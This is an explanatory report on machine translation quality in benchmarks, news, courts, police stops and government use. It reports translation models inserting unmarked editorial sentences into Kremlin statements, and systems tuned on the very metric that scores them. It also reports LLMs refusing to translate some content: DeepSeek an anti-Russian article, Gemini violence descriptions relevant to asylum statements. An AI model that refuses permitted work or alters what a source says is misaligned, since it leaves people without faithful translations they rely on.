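Almaghout and colleagues at Apple measured how well four LLMs agreed with professional annotators. The figures below are F1 scores averaged over English–German and Chinese–English. An error marked by an LLM counts as a match if it overlaps by at least one character with a human-marked error of the same type or severity.

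| Error | Two humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Any major error | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Any minor error | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The LLMs nearly matched the humans on mistranslations, but most did far worse on omissions and additions. The human scores were also low, so agreement with one annotator is an unreliable standard for both. The LLMs were also poor at locating errors. At least 80% of the character positions they gave did not match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to search for the words instead.

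The LLMs failed badly on Egyptian Arabic. Their instructions were to give zero to a translation in the wrong variety of a language. The human annotators did so consistently, but the LLMs gave high scores to translations in Modern Standard Arabic because the meaning was accurate.

Newer models may do better. Thellmann and colleagues compared programs with professional annotators on 225 passages from translated exam questions in nine languages. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the errors the annotators marked and had an F1 of 0.55. The largest xCOMET model scored 0.28, Mistral Large 0.23, GPT-4o mini 0.15 and Llama 4 0.13. These scores are not comparable with Apple's because the texts and matching rules differed. GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across the languages, each of which had only 25 passages and one annotator. In spot checks, GPT-5.2 sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning.

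The gap between software and people is wider on harder text. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best detectors in the 2025 WMT competition, all LLMs, reached an F1 of 9% to 13% for marking the exact characters that contain errors. A second human annotator reached 47%.

Some of the software's apparent false alarms may have been real errors that the annotators missed. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators rechecked WMT translations and found 90% of the errors the official annotators had marked. The official annotators had marked only 21% of the errors the skilled translators found. xCOMET and a judge based on GPT-4o covered 81% to 85% of the official errors but only 33% to 44% of those the skilled translators found. A detector's coverage can therefore look high because the annotators it is compared with missed many errors.

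The 2026 WMT error-detection task compares detectors on 21 language pairs. WMT matches each error a detector marks with at most one human-marked error and gives credit according to how much they overlap. Major errors count four times as much as minor ones. The organisers planned to run xCOMET and recent LLMs, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, as baselines. The human annotations come from a campaign for which *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the output of 48 systems. None of these errors has a recorded type, so the scores can show how well a detector finds errors in general, but not whether it is better at finding invented content than clumsy grammar.

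### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one sentence in 1,000 contains a serious change of meaning. A detector catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good sentences, which would be excellent by the standards above. In 100,000 sentences:

- 100 contain an error, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 99,900 are good, and the detector flags 999 of them.
- Of the 1,089 alarms, 90 are right, which is 8%.

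More generally, if e is the share of sentences with an error, R the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = R × e / [R × e + f × (1 − e)]

The same detector looks far better on a test set with many errors:

| Sentences with an error | Caught per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18,000 | 800 | 96% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 970 | 74% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
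| 0.033% | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |

The last row uses the rate of blatant hallucinations that Wu and colleagues found in unselected text. Researchers enrich their test sets with hallucinations because a random sample of a few hundred sentences might contain none. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, for example, drew on large pools of unfamiliar text to collect 111 English–Chinese hallucinations, which it tested alongside 154 faithful translations and some with lesser faults. But the precision measured on such a set does not carry over to everyday use.

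Requiring two detectors to agree could make alarms much more reliable. If each had the same 90% recall and 1% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes were independent, they would jointly catch 81 of the 100 errors and raise about ten false alarms, so 89% of the joint alarms would be right. But real detectors often make mistakes on the same sentences. For example, an alignment program and an entailment program can both mistakenly flag a free translation of an idiom. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke found only a weak to moderate correlation between their detector and the translation model's confidence, which suggests that combining the two could help.

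A detector with many false alarms can still help reviewers decide which sentences to leave unchecked. In the example, only 10 errors remain among the 98,911 sentences without an alarm, or about one in 9,900. A reviewer who reads the 1,089 flagged sentences removes 90% of the errors by checking about 1% of the text. In 2026, WMT added a task in which programs pick out error-free passages that could be published without further human work.

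### When systems are trained on the metric that scores them

Developers use automatic metrics to improve translation systems as well as to test them. They may train a model to produce high-scoring translations, or have it generate several translations and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods favor good translations, but also ones that the metric overrates.

In the real case of the German recycling instruction, the quality estimation program gave a higher score to the translation that lacked "only". A system that always kept the higher-scoring draft would drop the restriction. If its developers measured their progress with the same program, they would see the score rise.

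Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect by recalculating how well each metric ranked the 2025 systems without those that developers had probably tuned on metrics. The metrics that developers most often use for tuning, notably several variants of COMET, improved the most. Older metrics such as BLEU changed little, probably because few developers still tune systems on them. As judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 changed by less than 0.01. The researchers warn developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

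The organisers of the main translation competition similarly warned in their *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking might favor systems that use quality scores to choose among drafts. They said the human evaluation would replace that ranking. Wu, Troshin and colleagues used LLM judges to choose drafts for their 2026 entry. As more developers do this, LLM judges could become less reliable in the same way.

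## News and political language

Translated news stories often omit or move whole paragraphs of the original, usually deliberately. News translators routinely cut, reorder and explain material. Karen Stetting named this mixture of translating and editing "transediting" in a 1989 conference paper. Her examples include converting miles into kilometers, explaining references that foreign readers would not know, and dropping details that matter only to the original readers. Troqe and Marchan, who review later case studies, note that the people doing this work are usually trained journalists, not translators, and follow the norms of news production.

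Some publications check the result closely. Sara Bani's *An Analysis of Press Translation Process* (2006) describes how the Italian weekly *Internazionale* translates and edits foreign articles. An outside translator produces the Italian text, one editor compares it with the source, another proofreads it, a copy editor fits it into the issue, and the director has the final say. Even careful human editing can change a story's politics. Ji-Hae Kang's *Recontextualization of News Discourse* (2007) compared *Newsweek* stories about North Korea with the versions in the magazine's Korean edition and found that the Korean versions softened some negative descriptions of the North. Human news translations are therefore a poor standard of neutrality for judging machines.

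A news translator may select and explain facts, but not change them. Suppose a French news agency writes *Selon l'opposition, le ministre a menti à douze députés* ("According to the opposition, the minister lied to twelve deputies").

| Change | English version | Ordinary news editing? |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | According to the opposition, the minister lied to twelve members of the lower house. | Yes |
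| Cut | According to the opposition, the minister lied to deputies. | Usually |
| Lost attribution | The minister lied to twelve deputies. | No |
| Changed number | According to the opposition, the minister lied to twenty deputies. | No |

The third version drops one phrase, as many legitimate edits do, but it makes the newspaper state the opposition's accusation as fact.

Quotations allow even less freedom. An editor can shorten a quotation or paraphrase it without quotation marks, but the words inside the marks should match what the speaker said as closely as the new language allows. Disputed names need similar care, because choosing one can commit a news organization to a claim it didn't mean to make.

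### NHK's subtitles and the Senkaku Islands

Japan controls the Senkaku Islands, a small uninhabited group in the East China Sea. China claims them and calls them the Diaoyu Islands. On February 10, 2025, the English-language channel of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, reported China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. NHK streamed the channel online with live subtitles in nine languages. Google's AI produced these subtitles by translating the broadcast's English captions, according to *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025), a Jiji Press report in the AI Incident Database.

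The English report referred to the Senkaku Islands, but an NHK employee noticed that some of the Chinese subtitles used China's name for them, the Diaoyu Islands. The subtitles included a statement that Japan controlled the Diaoyu Islands and the phrase "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture". Neither government would have written that phrase, because Japan does not use the Chinese name and China does not accept that the islands belong to a Japanese prefecture.

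The system probably used "Diaoyu" because that is the usual name in Chinese texts. This approach is normally useful, as when it turns *Deutschland* into "Germany". An evaluator might accept the subtitle as accurate because both names refer to the same islands.

But each name also suggests who owns the islands. In an earlier incident at NHK, in August 2024, a Chinese newscaster departed from the script on the broadcaster's Chinese-language radio news and said that the islands were Chinese territory. Two English-language newspapers used different names when they covered the incident. The Japan Times (2024) called them the Senkaku Islands. *Japan's broadcaster NHK slammed*, Ryall's article for Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, called them the Diaoyu Islands and gave "Senkaku" as Japan's name for them.

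After that incident, NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, apologized at a meeting of the ruling party, and the newscaster lost his contract. In September 2024, the government issued a formal warning, which the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes in *NHK’s Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc* (2024). The ministry found that the broadcast conflicted with NHK's own program standards and with Japan's Broadcasting Act.

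The subtitles therefore failed most of the test for legitimate changes. The source implied which islands the report meant, but NHK's duties as a Japanese public broadcaster ruled out the Chinese name, NHK objected to it, and viewers who relied on the subtitles could not tell that the English was different. A Yahoo Japan News report in the same database, *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025), says that the service carried two notices: "This is an automatic translation" and "The translation may not be complete." These warned viewers of possible errors but did not identify the name of the islands as one.

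NHK shut the service down the same day, almost five years after its full launch, and announced the decision on February 12. Staff reviewing the previous week had already found similar mistakes. In *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025), a Yomiuri article that the database also reproduces, Inaba says the translations had proved unstable and NHK must urgently develop its own AI translation system. A new system could make the same mistake if it were trained on similar Chinese text. A fixed list of approved names would address this error more directly.

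Such lists are house style, which news organizations apply to their own writing too. On the day of NHK's announcement, its English bulletin, *at 18:00 (JST), February 12* (NHK Newsline, 2025), covered another dispute over a name. The Associated Press (AP) said that the White House had barred an AP reporter from the Oval Office because the agency would not follow President Trump's order renaming the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". A translation system that put the new name into an AP story would reverse a decision the agency had defended in public.

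### "Terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria"

A list of names works less well for words like "terrorist", because the right choice depends on who is speaking. *Comparative Analysis of Ideological Moderation and Bias in LLM Translation* (Levit, Zhitomirsky-Geffet and Pshititsky, 2026) compares how three LLMs translate politically sensitive texts between Hebrew and English, looking at terms such as "terrorist", "militant" and "Judea and Samaria", the Israeli government's name for the West Bank. ChatGPT-4 changed the politics of the texts the most, leaning left when it translated into English and right when it translated into Hebrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 kept closer to the source.

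The model could show this pattern without any political preference if it drifts toward the common wording of whichever language it is writing. Hebrew texts probably use "Judea and Samaria" more often than English ones, which usually have "the West Bank", so such a model would seem to lean left in English and right in Hebrew. But Claude and Gemini presumably learned from similar text and drifted less, so differences in how the companies trained their models probably mattered too. All three models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

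Levit and colleagues looked for bias by comparing each translation with its source, so they counted a model as neutral if it preserved the source's slant, whatever that was. If a Hebrew article calls someone a terrorist, "terrorist" is the neutral translation and "militant" softens the original.

Other researchers judge the wording itself. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025), a study of bias in news, discusses a headline about President Biden's response to a "Hamas Terrorist Attack on Israel". Under its annotation guidelines, "terrorist" counts as one-sided when the text gives no context about Palestinian grievances. The guidelines also list portrayals using "Zionist" or "occupation" among the signs of bias against Israel. Under these rules, a faithful translation of a biased headline would also count as biased, and a model could improve its score by toning the headline down.

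A translation can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. Comparison with the source is better for measuring faithfulness because it does not require researchers to settle the political dispute first. They must still decide which words in the two languages are equally strong, and people on different sides may disagree about that.

The source language can also affect a translation when the content is the same. *We're Cooked!* (Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Smirnov of a controversial document from a civil-society group. Of the translations from the Russian and Ukrainian versions, one made the document seem legitimate and the other made it seem illegitimate.

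### Whose speeches lose the most

A translation can also disadvantage a party without changing the views its speakers express, by making them less clear or persuasive. Lerner and Yvon, in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, looked for this in European Parliament speeches. They built a collection of 1.5 million sentences in 21 languages, with each speaker's political affiliation. The models translated speeches by the large parties of the left and right better than those by outsider parties.

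A follow-up, *On the Political Fairness of Multilingual Large Language Models*, traces the gap to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = e^(−C)

Here C is the average log-probability of the words, a kind of score that can also measure a translation model's confidence. A text with a C of −0.21 has a perplexity of 1.2, and one with a C of −1.13 has a perplexity of 3.1. The researchers found that translation quality after all training correlated with the model's perplexity after pretraining. They conclude that later training hardly changes the bias.

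This is plausible, since a model will have been trained on more text that resembles a mainstream speech. But the correlation could have other causes, such as outsider parties using more sarcasm, slang or invented words, which are hard to translate whoever says them. In either case, these parties' voters would be worse served.

Gorovaia and colleagues cite a study by Bladon and Bent that seems to contradict this result, since it attributes much of the geopolitical bias in LLMs to the training that follows pretraining. Both findings may be right. A model can translate a party's speeches badly because its training data included few like them, and favor one side in a border dispute because of how its developers later adjusted it.

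Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Sharkey (2025), in *Translation and Ideology in the Age of AI*, edited German sentences about the left and the right so that they had the same structure, then translated them with DeepL in December 2023. The same German verb became "are in favour of" for the Democrats, who wanted social change, and "advocate" for the Republicans, who wanted stability. Sharkey sees a bias to the left, because "advocate" makes the Republicans seem to be actively pushing their position. But the two expressions mean nearly the same thing, and Sharkey gives only two such pairs.

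The Democratic sentence contains a more obvious loss. The German phrase *sozialen Umbruch* is closer to "social upheaval" than to the translation's "social change", so the party sounds less radical in English than in German. Anyone who knows both languages can check this without a theory of how the left and the right use verbs.

Sharkey also found that DeepSeek-V3 translated an article blaming NATO's expansion for the war in Ukraine but refused a strongly anti-Russian one.

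### A political guess in a recipe

Gorovaia and colleagues tested how LLMs respond to politically loaded translation requests that don't name the target language. Using prompts in 17 languages, they asked eight models to translate recipes into the language of the "aggressor", "enemy", "coloniser" or "neighbour". A careful translator would ask the client which language they meant.

Many of the models guessed instead of asking for clarification. All eight produced Russian translations from prompts in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani, and Arabic translations from prompts in Hebrew. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked most often. Claude's translations covered only 11 combinations of prompt and output language, while GLM-5, a Chinese model, covered 42.

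The 15,680 responses cover only 1,568 different cases, because the researchers ran each of 196 prompts ten times on each model at temperature zero, where repeated answers should be nearly identical. Some pairings may reflect geography more than politics. Every model also went from Portuguese to Spanish, and Spain is Portugal's only neighbor by land. The paper's account of the Chinese models is also inconsistent. The abstract reports that they resolved conflicts silently, but in the results three of the four were among the models that explained their choices most.

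No newsroom would give such an instruction, so the study cannot show how often ordinary news translations contain political guesses. It does show that a model may act on a guess where a professional would have asked a question. News text leaves similar gaps. The English sentence about "its" missile programme, for example, became a Dutch sentence about North Korea's.

### When researchers read the news in translation

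Political scientists often study foreign news in machine translation, so changes made in translation can end up in their findings. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) collects reporting on the war in Ukraine, a quarter of it in Chinese or Russian. The researchers used NMT systems to translate these texts into English so they would be easier to analyze. To choose among three systems for Chinese, they had two native speakers evaluate ten articles from the state news agency Xinhua. For the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, they used the smallest M2M-100 model.

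The project classifies how articles frame the war, for example as a moral, legal or economic matter. If a translation system consistently weakened moral language in Russian articles, *Izvestia* would appear to moralize less than it does. Ten articles are enough to reveal nonsense, but not a slight, consistent shift in tone.

Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil is in the Details*, measured how several translation tools changed texts about political conflict in English, Arabic and Spanish. The tools distorted the texts considerably, leaving them with a smaller and less specialized vocabulary. Yet ConfliBERT, a language model built for conflict research, tended to do better on the translations than on texts originally written in the language. Osorio and colleagues attribute this to the simpler wording, which made the model's task easier. The higher scores were therefore not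 proof of good translation.

Some political content survives translation better than the rest. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) reports that moral meaning came through translation in texts collected for research on moral values. This is compatible with the other results, because a translation can preserve the fact that a writer is condemning something while making the condemnation milder or less specific.

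### Keeping, replacing or explaining a loaded term

Translators disagree about what to do when a source uses a term that they or their readers consider unfair. *Revisiting the notions of translation ethics in Saudi Arabia* describes the main division among scholars. Andrew Chesterman and Anthony Pym limit a translator's professional duties to the job at hand. Others, including Michael Cronin and Maria Tymoczko, believe that translators also have social and political responsibilities.

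The narrower view supports keeping the term, because readers of a foreign article usually want to know what its author said, and they cannot judge the author's politics if the translator has removed the evidence. The wider view gives a translator some reason to object, since translating the term also helps it spread. Sharkey quotes Mona Baker, who writes that translators can reproduce an ideology or dissociate themselves from it, if necessary by refusing the work.

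Human translators seem to keep loaded language most of the time. *The Effects of Politics and Ideology on the Translation* (Bánhegyi, 2025), a study of political newspaper articles, found that translators mainly try to satisfy their clients and reproduce the source's bias without questioning it. Bánhegyi thinks this reflects badly on the profession, but it may help readers who want to know how a biased newspaper covers a war.

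LLMs have a similar default. *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on translation problems in six languages where different ethical principles pointed to different solutions. Most models favored representing the source faithfully. When told to follow another principle, the models varied in how well they did so. A newsroom that asks a model to replace certain terms should therefore check that the model has replaced them and changed nothing else.

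Explaining the term is often a good compromise, as long as readers can tell the explanation from the translation. The GDELT Project warns that LLMs often fail to mark the difference. In its example, a Russian government statement says that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis, and the model adds a sentence calling this a false justification for an unprovoked invasion. Even a reader who agrees with the added sentence would be misled, because the translation makes the Russian government appear to admit that it is lying. The GDELT Project also reports seeing Kremlin statements rewritten to praise Ukraine's government and condemn Putin. It gives no counts, so it is unclear how common either problem is.

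Much of this dispute is easier to resolve once it is clear whose words the translation presents. In a quotation, the loaded term should stay because it is part of what the speaker said. An editor who thinks readers need a warning can add one outside the quotation marks. But if a newspaper publishes a translated story under its own name, its house style can reasonably change "terrorists" to "gunmen" in the reporter's own sentences, as it would in a story by its own staff. If the same story appears as an example of foreign press coverage, that change would hide the wording readers came to see.

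*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) similarly argues that the ethical choice depends on the text and the situation. A newspaper's foreign desk and someone monitoring propaganda therefore need different translation briefs for the same article.

### Checks before publication

In its August 2023 standards on generative AI, the Associated Press tells staff to treat anything such a tool produces as unvetted source material. This general rule covers machine translation, so a journalist has to check the output before the agency publishes it.

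NHK's subtitles could not have met that standard because the service translated captions in real time, so viewers saw each line before an editor could compare it with the English. NHK relied on its on-screen notices instead. After the Senkaku error, it decided that the service was not good enough to continue, even with the notices.

For live translation, newsrooms have to put most safeguards in place beforehand. They can decide how to translate disputed places, organizations and titles, and test those translations in full sentences. This would probably have prevented the use of "Diaoyu", but a list of names can't stop a system from dropping a phrase like "according to the opposition".

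With a written article, there is time for an editor to compare the translation with the original, as an editor at *Internazionale* does. The editor needs to read the source language. If time is short, the best places to start are quotations, attributions, numbers and disputed names, where ordinary news editing gives a translator the least freedom.

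## Police, courts and government documents

Court interpreters, unlike newspaper editors, may not cut passages or explain references. The standards for contract interpreters in US federal courts require a complete and accurate rendering that keeps the speaker's level of language, "without altering, omitting, or adding anything". The code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, an American professional body, extends this duty to hedges, false starts and repetitions. If a witness says "I, I think it was maybe blue" and the interpreter says "It was blue", the witness sounds more certain, and a jury may give the answer too much weight.

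Under skopos theory, a client could order a summary, but these codes don't allow an interpreter to give one. They also rule out explicitation, which translators of novels and news use routinely. An interpreter still has to specify details that the target language requires, such as a worker's sex in Russian. If such a detail isn't clear, the interpreter can ask the court for permission to ask the witness, whereas translation software usually just picks an option.

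### Laws with more than one original

Some laws have no single source text. Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 gives the English and French versions of federal statutes equal authority. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty authenticated in several languages generally has equal authority in each, and its terms are presumed to have the same meaning in all of them. If one version lacks a phrase that another contains, a court can't simply correct it against an original.

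In *R. v. Daoust* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada had to resolve a difference between the English and French versions of a criminal offense. Two men at a second-hand shop had bought goods from an undercover police officer who led them to think the goods were stolen. Prosecutors charged them with laundering the proceeds of crime. The English version of the offense listed several ways of handling such property and ended with "or otherwise deals with", a phrase that had no counterpart in the French version. The court applied the narrower meaning that both versions shared, which did not cover buying, and upheld the men's acquittal.

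A perfectly faithful English translation of the French statute would therefore have differed from the official English version. Someone who reads a foreign law through machine translation needs to know whether other versions have equal force, because even a flawless translation conveys only the version it was made from.

### "Can I search the car?"

Police in the United States may search a car without a warrant if the driver freely agrees. When the driver and the officer share no language, whether the search is legal can depend on how one question is translated. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora*, a federal judge in Kansas examined a faulty translation of such a question (Murguia, 2018).

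At about 3 a.m. on September 21, 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Omar Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish from the screen. This worked well enough for Wolting to learn where Cruz-Zamora was going and who owned the car.

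Wolting gave Cruz-Zamora a warning, said "Adios", and then asked if he could ask him more questions. After learning that the car held $7,700 in cash, Wolting asked to search it. He later remembered typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" and pointing two fingers at his eyes and then at the vehicle. He said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go". The car contained about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

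Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car?" in Spanish as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* means to look for something, while the usual verb for a police search is *registrar*. Read literally, the Spanish was a request for permission to look for a car that both men could see. The verb was the only error in a grammatical sentence with nothing added or omitted.

Sara Gardner, a professional interpreter, testified that Google Translate offers only literal translations and cannot take context into account. Her claim was too broad, because a neural system uses the other words in a sentence to translate each one. The officer's wording gave a clue to the meaning, since English speakers who want to find a car search *for* it. But the system had no information that a police officer was typing the question beside a highway.

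Back-translation would have exposed the problem. When someone put the Spanish question back into Google Translate, it came out as "Can I find the car." Wolting could have run that check in a few seconds without knowing Spanish.

The court also had no record of what Wolting typed or what appeared on the screen, although the patrol car's camera had recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers. Just before the apparent consent, Cruz-Zamora said in Spanish that something was in front of the car and that he was going to look for it. He may have been reading a confusing translation aloud. He then asked *¿Cómo?* ("What?" or "How?") and said no when Wolting asked if he understood. Wolting typed something else, and Cruz-Zamora replied, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." Gardner counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand a question.

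Prosecutors had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Murguia compared the case with two earlier ones from Kansas in which the court had accepted consent despite a language barrier. In one, the driver had read a written request in Spanish and agreed to it. In the other, the driver had described, in a recorded phone call from jail, giving the officer permission. The evidence of consent in this case was less clear, and Murguia did not treat standing by the road during the search as agreement.

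The prosecutors also argued that Wolting had acted in good faith. Courts sometimes admit evidence from an illegal search if the officer reasonably relied on another person's mistake. The prosecutors argued that Google had made the mistake, and that an officer who spoke no Spanish could not have checked a human interpreter's work either.

That comparison is partly fair, but an interpreter can notice confusion, ask what the officer means and testify later about what each person said. Murguia accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when better options existed. He barred the drugs from evidence.

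### How other courts have ruled

A year earlier, a federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result in a case involving almost the same Spanish words. In *United States v. Salas Antuna* (2017), as Murguia recounts, an officer used Google Translate to look up how to ask for consent, then asked *¿Puedo buscar?* while pointing to his eyes and the vehicle. The court acknowledged that the phrase was legally imprecise but held that the officer had reasonably relied on it. The officer had asked in English first, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk. Murguia thought this showed an understanding that Cruz-Zamora had never shown.

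Judges have even disagreed about the same stop. In December 2018, Pennsylvania trooper Jeremy Hoy pulled over Vismani Canales Carmenates for following a truck too closely. They passed a phone back and forth and spoke through Google Translate. Hoy gave Carmenates a warning, then asked if he could "see" the luggage. Hoy pointed at a duffle bag, and Carmenates pulled it out. Hoy pointed again, and Carmenates opened it. The bags contained marijuana.

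A trial judge barred the evidence, but a Pennsylvania Superior Court panel reversed that decision on appeal in *Com. v. Carmenates, V. (opinion)* (McLaughlin, 2020). The panel found that the app and gestures had let the two men understand each other sufficiently. It gave most weight to the fact that Carmenates knew Hoy wanted the bag open and opened it without complaint.

In December 2021, the Superior Court came to the opposite conclusion and upheld the trial judge. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), an interpreter's blog post, reports that the app left some of Carmenates's long answers untranslated and rendered part of another as "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". That was probably a garbled account of real objects, since Hoy had seen a big teddy bear in the back of the car. Hoy had professionally translated consent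 forms in his vehicle but did not use them.

In *PA Superior Court*, defense lawyer Goldstein explains that police in the state must now show that a person who speaks another language truly knew what they were giving up. This is stricter than the test the panel used in 2020. Pointing at a bag shows what an officer wants, but not whether the officer is asking or ordering. Carmenates testified that he thought he had to obey. A translated request for consent most needs to convey that the person can refuse.

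In another Pennsylvania case, a federal court doubted a translation that was probably correct. During a stop in February 2020, an officer named Conrad used Google Translate to ask a driver named Ramirez-Mendoza for consent to a search, and the app apparently used the word *registrar*. According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*, the court was not convinced that the app had translated the request accurately, because prosecutors offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search". The app had also produced bizarre translations earlier in the conversation. The judge still let the prosecution use the fentanyl that the officer had found, according to Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication*.

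| Case | How the officer asked | Could prosecutors use the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| *Salas Antuna*, Texas, 2017 | In English, then *¿Puedo buscar?*, with gestures | Yes |
| *Cruz-Zamora*, Kansas, 2018 | Probably *¿Puedo buscar el auto?*, with gestures | No |
| *Carmenates*, Pennsylvania, 2020 | Through the app, with gestures | Yes |
| *Carmenates*, Pennsylvania, 2021 | The same stop | No |
| *Ramirez-Mendoza*, Pennsylvania, 2021 | Through the app, apparently with *registrar* | Yes |

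The outcomes depended less on the accuracy of the Spanish than on other evidence that the driver had understood. They also can't be used to estimate how often such requests go wrong, because drivers rarely challenge a search in court unless the police found something. Stops in which a confused driver agreed and the officer found nothing are therefore mostly missing from the record.

### A greeting translated as a threat

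In the traffic stops, both people at least knew that software was translating and could see each other's confusion. But when someone translates another person's social media post, the person who wrote it may not know about the translation.

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". According to rpstranslations, Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before, and Israeli police took the post for a possible threat. They arrested the worker and questioned him for several hours before discovering the mistake. Reports from the time said no Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption before the arrest. Facebook apologized.

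This was a very serious case of added toxicity. The photograph made the error harder to spot because a threat beside a bulldozer seemed plausible. Checking the English version would not have helped, since it was violent too, so the police needed someone who could read the two words of Arabic.

The risk is greater if police use machine translation to screen posts in bulk. Real threats are so rare that even a system that seldom mistranslates a harmless post as a threat could create more false threats than there are real ones.

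### Asylum claims and newer systems

A small error can be just as damaging in an asylum claim, because officials often compare an applicant's accounts to test whether they are true. BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings* mentions mistranslated refugee and asylum claims in the United States among the public failures of AI translation. Andrew Deck described one in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), an article for the news site Rest of World. A Pashto-speaking woman had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but in her written statement she seemed to have been with other people. A US court rejected her claim because of the discrepancy. A translator later found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

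"We" is an ordinary English word, so it would not have looked like a mistake. An official comparing the interview with the statement would have seen the difference but had no reason to blame the translation.

All these errors came from systems that developers have since replaced or greatly improved. Newer models do well on formal legal writing. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on Swiss laws, summaries of court decisions and press releases, drawn from more than 180,000 matched pairs of texts. Large general models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best across document types. Systems built only for translation did well on laws but worse on court summaries.

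These results are encouraging for lawyers who need to read a foreign statute. They are weaker evidence for how well the systems would translate a frightened driver's words or a refugee's handwritten statement, where the language may be informal and only the speaker may know the facts. Swiss legal texts are also carefully edited, and their main languages, unlike Pashto, have plenty of training text. A system with a good average score could still occasionally write "we" where the original says "I".

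Unlike the trooper's software, an LLM can take a translation brief. An officer could tell it that a police officer is asking a driver for permission to look inside the car and that the driver may refuse. This would probably produce a better verb than *buscar*, but the officer still couldn't check the translation without help.

LLMs can also refuse to translate a passage, which older systems mostly did not do. Gemini refused to translate descriptions of violence and sexual abuse in Tekgürler's tests, and statements to police and asylum officers often contain them. If a system skipped such a sentence in a long statement, an asylum applicant could appear to have left out the most important part of the claim.

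### Canada's GCtranslate

Governments have begun to build their own translation tools. Canada's federal Translation Bureau trained GCtranslate, which translates between English and French, on its own translators' work. The bureau's parent department began using it in June 2025. Wider deployment started on April 30, 2026, and will continue until March 2027. The tool has translated more than 300 million words, or over 800,000 pages, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

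On November 3, 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported that GCtranslate had produced many errors in its first six months. Even one error per 10,000 words would produce 30,000 errors in 300 million words, so some are inevitable at that scale. It matters more how many of the errors changed the meaning and how many reached a reader who relied on the text.

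Parks Canada's launch message to employees, *Discover GCtranslate* (2026), warned that the tool might generate errors or inaccuracies. A slide presentation from the pilot period, Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, gives the example of "Bin" translated as *Poubelle*, which means a trash can and would be wrong for a storage bin or a person named Bin. With only one word to translate, the system has no context to determine which meaning is intended.

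The same slides report a user satisfaction rate above 90%. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a user who writes in English and can't read French well may be satisfied with a fluent translation that contains a serious error.

The presentation tells staff to consider what an error could do before they decide whether to involve a translator. Could it damage the government's reputation, lead to complaints or lawsuits, endanger someone's health or safety, or violate the Official Languages Act? It then sorts common documents accordingly:

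| AI translation is appropriate | Errors could have serious consequences |
|---|---|
| Informal emails and Teams messages | Laws, regulations and orders |
| Invitations to internal meetings | Cabinet and Treasury Board documents |
| Personal notes | Strategic plans |
| Minutes of internal meetings | Anything for public release, including safety advisories, contracts and web pages |

This is a sensible starting point, but a document's type is only a rough guide to the harm an error can do. Minutes may record who approved a payment or refused a request, and a missing "not" could mislead anyone who consults them later. Staff would catch such a case if they asked the questions about consequences for documents on the safe list too.

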